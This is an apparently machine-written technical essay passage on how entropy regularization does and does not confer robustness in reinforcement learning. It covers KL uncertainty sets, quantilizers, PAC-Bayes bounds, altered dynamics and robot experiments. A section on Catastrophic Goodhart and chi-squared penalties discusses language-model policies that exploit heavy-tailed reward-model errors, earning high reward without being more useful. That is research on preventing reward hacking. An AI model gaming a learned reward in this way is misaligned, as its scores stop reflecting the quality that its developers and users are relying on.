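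Even with the right timing, randomizing protects only the average over draws. Once the softmax agent has drawn action 2, that action's worst case is 0.307, and if the agent reconsidered at that moment, it would prefer to draw again. Raiffa's bettor has the same problem when the coin flip selects red, because the bettor is left with a plain bet on red. A program can easily avoid this problem by executing the action it samples without reconsidering. The hedge also depends on the decision maker being "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", which *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states as an assumption. Such a decision maker averages over known chances and is pessimistic about unknown ones. Randomizing does not help an operator who needs every run to go well.

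### Errors that go together

The literature on robust Markov decision processes classifies uncertainty sets by which errors the adversary can choose independently. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the error for each action in each state independently. If the reward for action 1 can be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 and the reward for action 2 anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, the possible pairs form a rectangle. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently for each state, but the errors within a state may constrain one another. The KL limit belongs to this broader class because it applies to a sum over all the actions in a state.

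When the errors are separate, a mixture's worst-case value is the average of the actions' worst-case values, weighted by their probabilities. In the rectangle, action 1 is worth at least 1.6 and action 2 at least 0.6, so no mixture guarantees more than 1.6. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the general result that (s,a)-rectangular sets always have a deterministic optimal policy.

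Grand-Clément's example, in which exactly one action has reward 1, depends on the two rewards being linked. If the adversary could set each reward to 0 or 1 separately, it would set both to 0, and flipping a coin would guarantee nothing. The coin flip guarantees 1/2 on average only because the agent knows that when one action's reward is 0, the other's is 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) is usually credited with showing how much such links matter. It shows that for general uncertainty sets, every policy with the best worst case may have to be random and may have to depend on the history of the episode.

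Coupling and timing are closely related. Grand-Clément shows that a problem with an (s,a)-rectangular set is equivalent to a game in which the agent picks an action and the adversary then responds to it. With a convex s-rectangular set, the players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. So an adversary who is bound by the KL limit but sees the action has the same power as one who can cut each reward separately by log 2.

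The number of actions the agent should mix depends on how many ways the errors can vary. Grand-Clément proves that, when the dynamics are uncertain, some optimal policy mixes at most d + 1 actions in a state where the uncertainty set has d dimensions. The same reasoning works for rewards. If a single unknown number governs all the errors in a state, mixing two actions is enough, even if there are 100 to choose from. A softmax policy gives all 100 some probability, which is justified only if the errors can vary in at least 99 independent directions.

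Coupling does not always lead to randomness either. Suppose the adversary can only cut rewards, by at most B in total across the two actions. It will apply the full cut to the action that the agent takes more often. With rewards of 2 and 1, always taking action 1 guarantees 2 − B, and choosing 50/50 guarantees 1.5 − B/2. If B is below 1, the gap between the rewards, always taking action 1 is best. Once B exceeds 1, the best policy jumps to 50/50. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reviews further conditions under which s-rectangular sets have deterministic optimal policies.

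Errors in the reward can also be correlated across states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the rewards in two states depend on the same unknown number t, which lies between 0 and 1. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state B, the agent can choose a safe action that gives 0 or a risky one that gives 2t − 1. An agent that is sure to start in B should choose the safe action, because the risky one may give −1. An agent that is equally likely to start in A or B should choose each action in B with probability one half. The risky action gives a high reward when t is high, which is when the reward in A is low, so choosing it half the time offsets the variation in A. This random policy guarantees an average reward of 0.25, while always choosing the same action in B guarantees only 0.

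Shared errors of this kind are probably common, since misjudging the weight of one feature in a reward function affects every state where that feature appears. But the KL adversary chooses separately in each state, so an entropy-regularized agent would randomize in B by the same amount wherever it started.

The KL limit looks more natural for rewards learned from comparisons, because knowing which of two answers people prefer can determine the difference between the rewards but not their overall level. In the earlier example of a plain overestimate of action 1, the true rewards of 1.8 and 1 fell outside the KL set. Rewards of 1.905 and 1.105 have the same difference, so they fit the comparisons equally well, but they fall inside the set. In this setting, the rule that cuts to some rewards must come with raises to others is partly a convention about where to put zero. The guarantee depends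 on the same convention, so it doesn't cover the absolute quality of the answers.

### Other penalties and their adversaries

Shannon entropy, the kind used so far, is one measure of spread among many, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that other entropies lead to other uncertainty sets. The Tsallis entropies replace the logarithm with a power. One of them, 1 − Σ π(a)², is the chance that two independent draws from the policy differ. Brekelmans and colleagues cover this case with their α-divergence at α = 2, for which the penalty is

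(τ/2) × [Σ π(a)²/ρ(a) − 1]

The bracket is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy ρ. With a reward of 2 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, a uniform reference and temperature 1, the best Tsallis policy takes action 1 with probability 0.75, close to the softmax policy's 0.731. But at temperature 0.5, the Tsallis policy always takes action 1, while the softmax policy still takes action 2 about one time in eight.

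Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a policy that protects against reward errors without an entropy term. A quantilizer starts from a reference policy that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by estimated reward, and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With 100 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the ten highest-ranked at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so if the actions do hidden harm that averages C under that policy, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most C/q. Taylor proved that no policy with the same protection has a higher expected estimated reward.

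The matching adversary makes hidden cuts to the actions' rewards, with the average cut under the reference policy limited to C. When the reference policy makes two actions equally likely, this is the budget of cuts described above, with B = 2C. Unlike the KL adversary, this one can lower one reward without raising another, so it covers the simple case in which one reward is too high and the others are right.

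| What the adversary may do to rewards of 2 and 1 | Best probability of action 1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each separately by up to 0.693 | 1 | 1.307 |
| Change them within the KL limit, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 1.620 |
| Change them within the Tsallis limit, τ = 1 | 0.75 | 1.625 |
| Cut them by at most 0.6 in total | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cut them by at most 1.5 in total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A sceptic could object that finding an adversary for entropy is no evidence that entropy protects against anything a designer has reason to fear, because anyone can take a convex penalty, compute its conjugate and call the result an adversary. This is a fair account of where the KL set came from, though Derman and colleagues derive the penalty from the set. The robustness guarantee holds either way, but the existence of an adversary does not explain why the policy is a good idea unless there is an independent reason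 to expect the kind of errors the KL set describes.

Statistics offers one such reason. Suppose the overestimates Δ(a) are random, each with a normal distribution of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(Δ/τ) under the reference policy then has expected value exp(σ²/2τ²), and with probability at least 95 percent it is no more than 20 times that. Putting this into the inequality behind the KL set gives, for every policy at once,

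Σ π(a)Δ(a) ≤ τ KL(π ‖ ρ) + σ²/(2τ) + τ log 20

Only the KL term depends on the policy, so an agent that wants to maximize the reward this bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence should maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, and the argument does not require an opponent.

The bound is very loose in small problems. At τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the last two terms come to 3.12, more than either reward in the two-action example. With so few actions, one can calculate the 95 percent figure directly, assuming the two errors are independent. Always taking action 1 then delivers at least 1.18 with 95 percent confidence, compared with 1.09 for the softmax policy. At σ = 1, the figures are 0.36 for action 1 and 0.45 for the softmax policy. The softmax policy has the higher figure once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.74, because independent errors partly cancel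 when the policy mixes actions. The case for randomness therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the gap between the rewards.

### Errors too large for the penalty

The PAC-Bayes argument holds only if the average of exp(Δ/τ) is finite. The average is finite for normal errors, but it is infinite at every temperature for heavy-tailed errors, such as those with power-law tails, because they produce extreme values much more often.

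Suppose every action has a true reward of 0, and the estimates are correct except for one action, whose reward is overestimated by 1,000. The reference policy takes that action once in a million times. Moving 1 percent of the probability to it raises the estimated reward by 10 and adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Taking it every time brings the divergence to log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. At temperature 1, that penalty is small next to the estimated gain of 1,000, so the agent takes the worthless action almost every time. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the adversary in the KL set can cut this action's reward by at most 13.8.

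The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty as probability concentrates on an action that the reference policy rarely takes. With the chi-squared penalty at the same temperature, the agent takes the overestimated action about once in 1,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it once in 100,000 times. The KL penalty protects the agent only if the exponential of the error has a small average under the reference policy, and here that average is astronomically large. The chi-squared penalty requires a small average of the squared error, which is 1 here. The quantilizer requires only a small average of the error itself, which is 0.001.

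Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this problem for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers commonly train these models to score well on a reward model learned from human ratings, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When the error is light-tailed and their other assumptions hold, relaxing the KL penalty does make the model more useful. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. The failure is therefore more of a concern for rewards from other sources than for the reward models they tested.

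Later work changed the penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues added a chi-squared term to a standard method of training on preferences and proved that the resulting method is less prone to exploiting errors in the learned reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan also used a chi-squared penalty but applied it to occupancy, meaning how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

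Occupancy matters because one unusual action can change which states the agent visits afterwards. Suppose the reference policy turns onto a side road 1 percent of the time. Under a per-action penalty, an agent that always turns incurs log 100, or 4.6 nats, at the junction. If it then drives as the reference policy would on that road, it incurs no further penalty, however long it stays and however wrong the rewards there are. An occupancy penalty also depends on how much time the agent spends on the side road.

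These penalties all discourage the agent from relying too heavily on its own estimates, but they don't all reward randomness, and the Tsallis agent above sometimes acts deterministically. Someone worried mainly about large errors in the reward would have little reason to choose Shannon entropy over the alternatives.

### Trying again

An agent that can see its rewards and remember them needs much less randomness. In Grand-Clément's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has an expected return of 5. If it tosses once, looks at the reward, and then always takes the rewarded action, its expected return is 9.5. If the adversary may also choose rewards between 0 and 1, it would give both actions a reward of 0.5. The agent would then have nothing to discover, and its guaranteed expected return would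 fall back to 5.

The KL set does contain such in-between rewards, so memory cannot raise the guarantee for this set above 1.620 per step. But if the altered rewards stay fixed and the agent observes them without noise, it needs to randomize only once, and a deterministic choice meets the guarantee from the next step on. Suppose the agent draws action 1 and receives 1.5. The KL limit then implies that action 2 gives at least 2.046, so the agent can switch to action 2 permanently. If action 1 had given 1.62 or more, the agent could have stayed with it.

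Eysenbach and Levine also describe a problem in which randomness helps an agent that has no adversary and simply averages over its beliefs. One of several actions is the right one. The agent has a belief p(a) about which it is, and it keeps trying until it succeeds, using the same policy each time. If the right action is a, the average number of tries is 1/π(a), so the agent wants to minimize

Σ p(a)/π(a)

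The solution gives each action a probability proportional to the square root of p(a). The paper's examples include a cookie hidden in one of two jars and a doctor who prescribes treatments until the patient stops coming back.

With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, their square roots are 0.894 and 0.447, so the agent should choose the more likely action two-thirds of the time.

| Policy | Average number of tries |
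|---|---|
| Always the likelier action | Infinite |
| 50/50 | 2 |
| 80/20, matching the beliefs | 2 |
| 67/33, the square-root rule | 1.8 |
| Likelier action first, then the other | 1.2 |

An entropy-regularized agent at temperature 1 follows the square-root rule if its reward for each action is half the logarithm of its belief that the action is the right one. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on ten problems with five actions each. The agent received noisy versions of those rewards, and its policy converged to the one that needs the fewest tries, on average, to find the right action. The test checks the algebra, but Eysenbach and Levine supplied the right reward themselves, and they concede that the theorem leaves open where such a reward would come from in practice. Conversely, the softmax agent with rewards of 2 and 1 acts optimally if it must search without memory and believes with probability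 0.881 that action 1 is the right one.

They connect their results to probability matching, the habit of choosing options in proportion to how often each is rewarded, which psychologists have documented in people and many animals. The square-root rule fits that habit poorly. In this problem, matching takes 2 tries on average, no better than tossing a coin.

An averaging agent randomizes here because it cannot remember which actions have failed. A policy that never tries the less likely action fails forever in the one case out of five where that action is right, and without memory the agent can avoid this only by giving that action some chance on every try. An agent that remembers its failures, as the doctor in the example would by keeping notes, tries the likelier action first and then the other if that fails. It needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 tries on average and never randomizes. With 100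 equally likely actions, the average is 100 tries without memory and 50.5 with it.

Some real agents lack memory. A company may run thousands of copies of a program that share no records, or a robot may restart after each failure with no record of what it tried. Randomness keeps such agents from repeating the same mistake indefinitely, though giving them a list of what has already failed would work better.

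## Worst-case dynamics and what entropy cannot protect against

So far the adversary has altered only the rewards. The environment can also respond to actions differently than it did in training. A floor may be more slippery, or a bus engine may wear out faster than the manager assumed. The 2021 paper by Eysenbach and Levine also has a theorem about such changes, but it is weaker than the result for rewards and requires the agent to train on a different reward from the one people care about.

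### The theorem

Write p(s′|s,a) for the original probability of moving to state s′, and q(s′|s,a) for the adversary's altered version. The theorem applies to episodes of T steps with positive rewards, at temperature 1. The agent trains on a pessimistic reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which is high when an action has unpredictable results. The uncertainty set contains all altered dynamics q for which

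E[ Σ over steps of log Σ p(s′|s,a)/q(s′|s,a) ] ≤ ε

The inner sum runs over every action and every next state, and the expectation covers the states that the policy visits under the original dynamics. Let J(π; p, r) stand for expected return plus policy entropy under dynamics p and reward r. The theorem, as published, states that for some budget ε larger than the policy's entropy,

min over q of J(π; q, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T)

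So an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy on r̄ raises a floor under its worst-case performance on r.

The logarithm gives more weight to the steps with the lowest rewards. Rewards of 1 and 3 over two steps have the same sum as rewards of 2 and 2, but the right-hand side, without its entropy terms, is 3.46 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

Dividing by T makes differences in reward small compared with the entropy terms. An agent that chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 ten times in a row takes the better action 51.7 percent of the time if it trains on the pessimistic reward, and 73.1 percent if it trains on the rewards themselves. The next-state entropy can have an even larger effect. In a ten-step problem, an action with ten equally likely outcomes earns a bonus of log 10, which makes it exactly as attractive, all else equal, as an action with only one possible outcome and a reward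 ten billion times larger.

Eysenbach and Levine point out that the theorem also applies in reverse, so training an agent with an entropy bonus implicitly solves a robust problem for some other reward. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between an action with reward 2 and one with reward 1, and outcomes are deterministic. The other reward is then e²⁰ for the first action and e¹⁰ for the second. The theorem's lower bound therefore applies to a task in which the first action's reward is about 22,000 times the second's.

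### Altered dynamics as altered rewards

The proof turns a change in the dynamics into a change in the rewards. One can compute the return under q from episodes generated under p by weighting each episode according to how much more or less likely q makes it. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and using this fact twice gives

log(return under q) ≥ log T + E[(1/T) Σ log r] − E[Σ log(p/q)]

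Here the altered dynamics act like a cut of log(p/q) in the reward at each step. The inequality behind the reward result then limits the total cut:

E[Σ log(p/q)] ≤ ε − (total policy entropy + total next-state entropy)

For a fixed budget, the adversary can do less damage to a more random policy, because the uncertainty set counts a change to any action equally, whether or not the agent uses that action. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two roads, and both are certain to reach the customer. For each road, let p be the original probability of arriving and q the probability after the adversary changes the dynamics. The adversary can make any changes that keep the sum of p/q over the two roads at or below 4. If the robot always takes the left road, the adversary can reduce its chance of arriving to 1/3 by changing only that road. If the robot chooses a road by tossing a coin, the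 adversary's best choice is to reduce the chance on each road to 1/2, so the robot's worst-case chance of arriving rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Combining the two inequalities gives

worst-case return ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T − ε)

The published bound lacks the final −ε. Its proof drops a constant when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty, as the proof of the reward theorem does. A simple example shows that the constant is needed. In a ten-step episode, every step gives a reward of 1 and every state offers two actions with deterministic outcomes. The return is then 10 under any dynamics, and an agent that chooses each action with equal probability has a return plus entropy of 16.9. The published formula gives a lower bound of 10,240, which exceeds both values.

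Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include the budget ε in their bounds and note that earlier versions omitted either the budget or the temperature. If ε is the same for every policy, including it does not change which policy has the highest lower bound.

Even the corrected theorem gives only a lower bound on the worst case over dynamics, so a higher bound for one policy may only mean that the bound is tighter there. In the ten-step example, a budget of 10 log 2 is just large enough to admit the original dynamics and no others. The bound is then 10 for the uniform policy, 3.3 for the 73/27 split and 0.01 for a deterministic policy, although all three are certain to collect 10. The reward theorem gives an equality, so the policy that maximizes the regularized objective also maximizes the worst case.

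### How much change the entropy covers

To show that the uncertainty set is not trivially small, Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for discrete actions, the budget ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. They conclude that a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger set. Many implementations adjust the temperature automatically to keep the entropy above a target, which on this view sets a minimum budget.

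But a budget equal to the policy's entropy allows no change to the dynamics. Because the probability q is at most 1, the ratios p/q add up to at least 1 for each action and at least n for n actions. Any dynamics, including the original, therefore use at least log n of the budget per step, while the policy's entropy is at most log n. If the policy is uniform and every action has a deterministic outcome, the budget admits only the original dynamics. Otherwise, it is too small even for those.

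The lemma's exact formula for the budget has a second term, which measures how surprising the original outcomes would be under the adversary's dynamics. That term can make the budget large enough to cover real changes. But it depends on what the adversary does, so the policy's entropy alone doesn't determine the size of the set.

Eysenbach and Levine's worked example has the same difficulty. States and actions are numbers between −10 and 10, and the next state is a linear function of both plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. They calculate the cost per step as

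β²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20

The constants alone come to 5.65 nats. The integral in the paper's appendix gives ½ log(8π) instead of log(8√π), which lowers the constants to 4.61 nats. The uniform policy has the highest possible entropy on this interval, log 20 or 3.00 nats, and a normally distributed action with standard deviation 1 has only 1.42 nats. Both totals for the constants exceed these entropies, so a budget equal to the policy's entropy does not cover even a shift of zero.

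A designer can choose a larger budget, but this lowers the floor. To cover a shift of 1, the budget must be 5.11 nats per step. The uniform policy's entropy and the next-state entropy together offset 4.42 nats of that. The remaining 0.69 nats halve the floor at every step, which reduces it by a factor of about 1,000 over ten steps. For the normally distributed action, the floor falls by a factor of nearly ten at every step.

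The shape of the set is also a problem because it excludes some basic changes to the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine observe that on an unbounded line, the adversary's penalty would be infinite if it kept the original noise level, so the set excludes a steady crosswind that shifts every next state and changes nothing else. The set also excludes a new wall, because p/q is infinite for a move that used to succeed and now never does.

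Eysenbach and Levine's set of altered dynamics differs from the sets that robust control normally uses, such as those defined by limits on KL divergence, and they warn that entropy regularization may not protect against changes within those standard sets. They also acknowledge that the pessimistic reward requires the entropy of the next state, which is hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere. Derman and colleagues call the link between entropy and altered dynamics weak, and object that the analysis treats errors in rewards and errors in dynamics separately. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine suggest addressing this objection by including the reward in the state, so that a change in the dynamics can also change the reward.

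### Why no proof can turn the bound into an equality

Ashlag and colleagues proved that the gap between the bound and the worst case is unavoidable. Suppose that for every reward function, the worst-case return over some set of dynamics equals

expected return + Ω(π, p)

where Ω is any regularizer that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. Policy entropy is one example. The set of dynamics may depend on the policy and the original dynamics too.

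Suppose every action in every state gives the same reward. The return is then the same under all dynamics, so the worst case equals the ordinary return and Ω must be zero. This holds for every policy and all original dynamics, so Ω is zero everywhere. The argument does not apply to an adversary who alters rewards, because it can make equal rewards unequal.

Entropy regularization and worst-case planning can pick different policies, though the theorem does not rule out that they pick the same one in some problems. In the one-step choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the episode ends before the dynamics can matter, so always taking the first action has the best worst case. The softmax agent still gives up 0.269 in expected reward, and protection against altered dynamics cannot justify that loss.

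### Tail risk

The worst-case approach addresses possible errors in the model. Someone who trusts the model may still worry about bad luck. A common measure of that risk is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few percent of episodes. Ashlag and colleagues proved that for any temperature, there are problems in which entropy regularization worsens this average by an arbitrarily large amount.

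The construction offers a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same expected return. Suppose the safe action returns 1, while the gamble returns −100 one time in five and 26.24 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. An agent that maximizes only expected return always takes the safe action, so its worst 5 percent of episodes average 1. At temperature 1, the entropy-regularized agent gambles almost half the time. About one episode in ten therefore returns −100, so its worst 5 percent average −100.

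If the bad outcome is −1,000,000 and a larger prize keeps the average at 0.99, the agent behaves exactly the same way. At a lower temperature, a smaller difference between the two averages gives the same result. The entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities, so the agent treats a safe action and a gamble with the same average alike.

Entropy can also improve tail outcomes. If the gamble averages 1.01 and returns −100 only 6 percent of the time, an ordinary agent always gambles, and its worst 5 percent of episodes average −100. The regularized agent gambles about half the time, and its worst 5 percent average about −60. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against bad luck, but it does not show that entropy usually makes agents more reckless.

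### Entropy over states

An agent can also receive a bonus for state entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its visits over the states. Ashlag and colleagues show that this bonus, like the one for policy entropy, protects against an adversary who alters rewards. With policy entropy, the adversary sets its worst-case rewards from the action probabilities in each state, which they describe as local information. With state entropy, the adversary also uses how often the agent visits each state, which is global information about the agent's behaviour.

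The difference between policy entropy and state entropy matters when an agent can vary its actions without varying its route. For example, two corridors of ten squares might end in equal rewards. Each square in the first corridor offers two actions that both move the agent forward, and each square in the second offers one. At temperature 1, an agent with a policy-entropy bonus enters the first corridor 99.9 percent of the time, because there are 1,024 ways to walk down it. If the reward at the end of that corridor disappears, the agent nearly always gets nothing. An agent with a state-entropy bonus divides its visits evenly between the corridors, so it gets nothing half the time.

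For altered dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues derive a lower bound by the same route as Eysenbach and Levine:

worst-case expected reward ≥ exp(E[log r] − τ(log S − H(d)) − ε)

Here S is the number of states and H(d) is the entropy of d, the distribution of states the agent visits. Membership in the set depends on how often the agent visits each state under the original and perturbed dynamics. The original dynamics use none of the budget, which makes ε easier to interpret than in the earlier theorem. The set still excludes a wall that completely stops the agent from reaching a state it used to visit.

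Adding policy entropy at the same temperature gives a bound for the same set of dynamics, but it subtracts a further τ(log n − H(π)), averaged over the states visited, inside the exponential. For a 73/27 policy at temperature 1, this lowers the bound by about 10 percent. The set does not grow because the policy is the same under both dynamics, so only the state frequencies can change. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that either bound is tight, and they say that policy entropy may still help in some settings, so the weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean a less robust agent.

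### A penalty that depends on the value function

Altered dynamics can hurt an agent only if some states are worth more than others. A regularizer that protects against them therefore has to take into account what the states are worth. Derman and colleagues worked out such a regularizer by starting from the uncertainty set. When the errors in each state lie within a ball of fixed radius, the robust value of a policy is exactly its value with this penalty at each step:

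(c₁ + c₂ γ ‖V‖) × ‖π‖

c₁ and c₂ are the radii for errors in the rewards and in the dynamics, respectively, and γ is the discount factor. ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities, and ‖V‖ is the same for the values of all states. Protecting against reward errors requires only the c₁ term, which depends only on the policy, whereas protecting against errors in the dynamics involves the value function V, which depends on the rewards.

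This penalty does favour randomness, since ‖π‖ is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.707 for a coin toss. But unlike an entropy bonus, it does not always make the best policy random. With action values of 2 and 1, the agent randomizes only if the bracketed term is greater than the gap between them, which is 1. As before, the best policy is deterministic if the adversary chooses the errors for each action separately.

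Their penalty seems wrong when rewards are constant. If every state has the same positive value, altered dynamics should do no harm, but ‖V‖ is still positive. This happens because the ball includes altered probabilities that add up to less than one, which in effect lets the adversary end the episode early and take away the remaining rewards. If the probabilities must add up to one, the penalty depends instead on how far the state values lie from their average. For the bus engine, with values of 5.345 and 4.310, ‖V‖ is 6.87, while the corresponding measure of spread is 0.73. With constant rewards the spread is zero, as the theorem of Ashlag and colleagues requires.

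### Relative entropy as a limit on nature

Control theorists had been protecting systems against altered dynamics for decades before these papers. They also used KL divergence, which they usually call relative entropy, but they applied it to the environment and gave the agent's policy no entropy bonus. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the approach to David Jacobson in 1973 and says Peter Whittle extended it in 1981 and 1990. Their risk-sensitive methods evaluate an uncertain result by an average of exponentials, which gives bad outcomes extra weight.

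One can also describe such a controller as playing against nature. Nature replaces the original distribution p of the next state with another distribution q and pays a price λ for each nat of relative entropy. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the identity that connects the two descriptions:

−λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] = min over q of { E_q[V] + λ KL(q ‖ p) }

The left side resembles the soft value formula with its signs reversed. In the soft value, the agent chooses its actions to make the total large, whereas here nature chooses the next state to make it small. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) explains that changing the sign of λ gives an optimistic agent that expects nature to help.

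Consider a gamble that gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, where nature can change the probabilities but incurs a penalty weighted by λ = 1. Nature raises the probability of getting 0 from 0.5 to 0.881. This lowers the expected reward to 0.238, and adding nature's penalty of 0.328 gives the gamble a total value of 0.566. A cautious agent that uses this value always chooses a sure reward of 0.9 over the gamble, while an agent that maximizes expected reward under the original probabilities chooses the gamble.

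The cautious agent gains nothing by tossing a coin between the two actions. If nature responds to each action separately, the coin toss is worth the average of 0.9 and 0.566, which is 0.733. If nature can also bias the coin under the same penalty, the toss is worth 0.719. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) establishes the link between the robust and risk-sensitive descriptions for multi-step problems, where the optimal policy is again deterministic.

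Caution can also make a controller act more forcefully. Suppose a controller wants to keep a quantity x near zero. It chooses an adjustment a, and the next value of x is x + a plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The cost is a² plus the square of the next x. The ordinary solution is a = −x/2. If an adversary can alter the noise at a penalty of 4 per nat of relative entropy from the original distribution, the solution becomes a = −2x/3, which is a stronger correction but still deterministic. At a penalty of 2 or less per nat, the adversary can make the cost, net of the penalty, arbitrarily large under any controller.

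*Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the relative entropy between the expected noise and the actual noise. This limit allows for a steady crosswind, which Eysenbach and Levine's set excludes. Shifting normal noise of standard deviation 1 by β gives a relative entropy of β²/2 and requires no additional noise. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* treats the case where the controller sees only noisy measurements. The controller is found by solving two matrix equations, and it computes its action from the measurements by a fixed rule.

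In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent (2014) apply the same idea to a decision maker who fears that an approximate model is wrong. They relate several versions of the game against nature to one another, to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory, and to risk-sensitive control. The same cautious rule can therefore come from distrust of a model or from dislike of risk.

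Someone who mainly wants protection against altered dynamics can now train for it directly. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) lists several recent algorithms that learn policies for dynamics within a KL limit. Some are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience without a model of the environment.

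## Experiments on robustness and on the cost of entropy

The theorems give little indication of how much an entropy bonus helps on a realistic control task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) ran the first systematic tests. In most of them, they trained soft actor-critic on a simulated robot and then changed something before evaluating the trained policy.

### Heavier robots, new obstacles and a moved hole

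The first test changed the masses of three simulated legged robots. It compared soft actor-critic with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, and with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods that train for robustness by having a second player interfere. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and each policy was evaluated over 30 episodes. At a large temperature, soft actor-critic did at least about as well as PR-MDP and NR-MDP.

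Soft actor-critic is also newer than the algorithm that the competing methods build on, so its advantage might not come from the entropy term. Eysenbach and Levine therefore gave the competing methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. These changes didn't help much, except that PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for the heaviest hopping robots.

In another test, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, and a row of small blocks appears across the direct route after training. The two agents used the same code and differed only in temperature (0.01 and 0.00001). Over 100 episodes, the agent with the higher temperature used many routes and often got around the blocks, while the other always used the same route and almost always hit them.

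In another test, the puck jumped in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents at every temperature did well without the jump, but only those with the highest temperature coped with large jumps. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that robustness requires a relatively large temperature.

In the test closest to the theory, a robot must put a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the shift of the hole that reduced its performance most. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

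The disturbance here targets the policy, which affects the comparison. Suppose ten routes are equally good and an obstacle blocks one of them. An agent that always takes the blocked route never arrives, while an agent that picks a route at random arrives nine times in ten. But if the obstacle lands on a random route, both agents arrive nine times in ten on average. An obstacle across the direct path, or a search for the worst hole position, therefore gives an agent with varied routes an advantage that it would not have against random disturbances.

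Eysenbach and Levine describe these tests as runs of ordinary soft actor-critic on standard tasks. The tests therefore do not check the theorem about altered dynamics, which requires training on a pessimistic reward.

They also tested altered rewards on four standard control tasks, with five seeds and a temperature of 0.2. Soft actor-critic and an algorithm without the entropy bonus both earned high ordinary returns, but only soft actor-critic did well under the worst-case rewards. That result was nearly guaranteed, because soft actor-critic trains to maximize the ordinary reward plus the entropy bonus, which equals the average worst-case reward.

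A smaller test is more informative because its candidate rewards do not come from the entropy formula. It uses the method described earlier, in which a designer looks for a pessimistic reward function covering a given list of candidates. On ten problems with five actions and five random candidates each, the method reached 91 percent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 percent for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56 percent for planning with each action's lowest candidate reward.

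### Scattered blocks and large walls

Ashlag and colleagues compared policy entropy and state entropy, with 25 seeds and 200 evaluation episodes per policy. For each bonus they used the largest temperature that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5 percent, so no agent could become robust by largely giving up on the task. The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had some policy entropy, which kept training stable.

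Most of the tests use an empty 8-by-8 grid. The agent can step forward or turn, and it earns a reward only when it reaches the opposite corner.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven blocks on random squares | Both bonuses help, policy entropy slightly more |
| A long wall in a random column | State entropy does much better than policy entropy or no bonus |
| Goal on a random square | Policy entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

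State entropy regularization also did substantially better in the puck-pushing task when a wall blocked the direct path, which fits the earlier example of the two corridors.

The result for scattered blocks needs a different explanation, because the blocks fall at random, so varying the route gains nothing on average. The random agent probably benefits from trying again. A deterministic agent that hits a block and does not react to it will push against it for the rest of the episode, while a random agent eventually turns. The memoryless agent searching for a cookie benefited from randomness in the same way, with no adversary involved.

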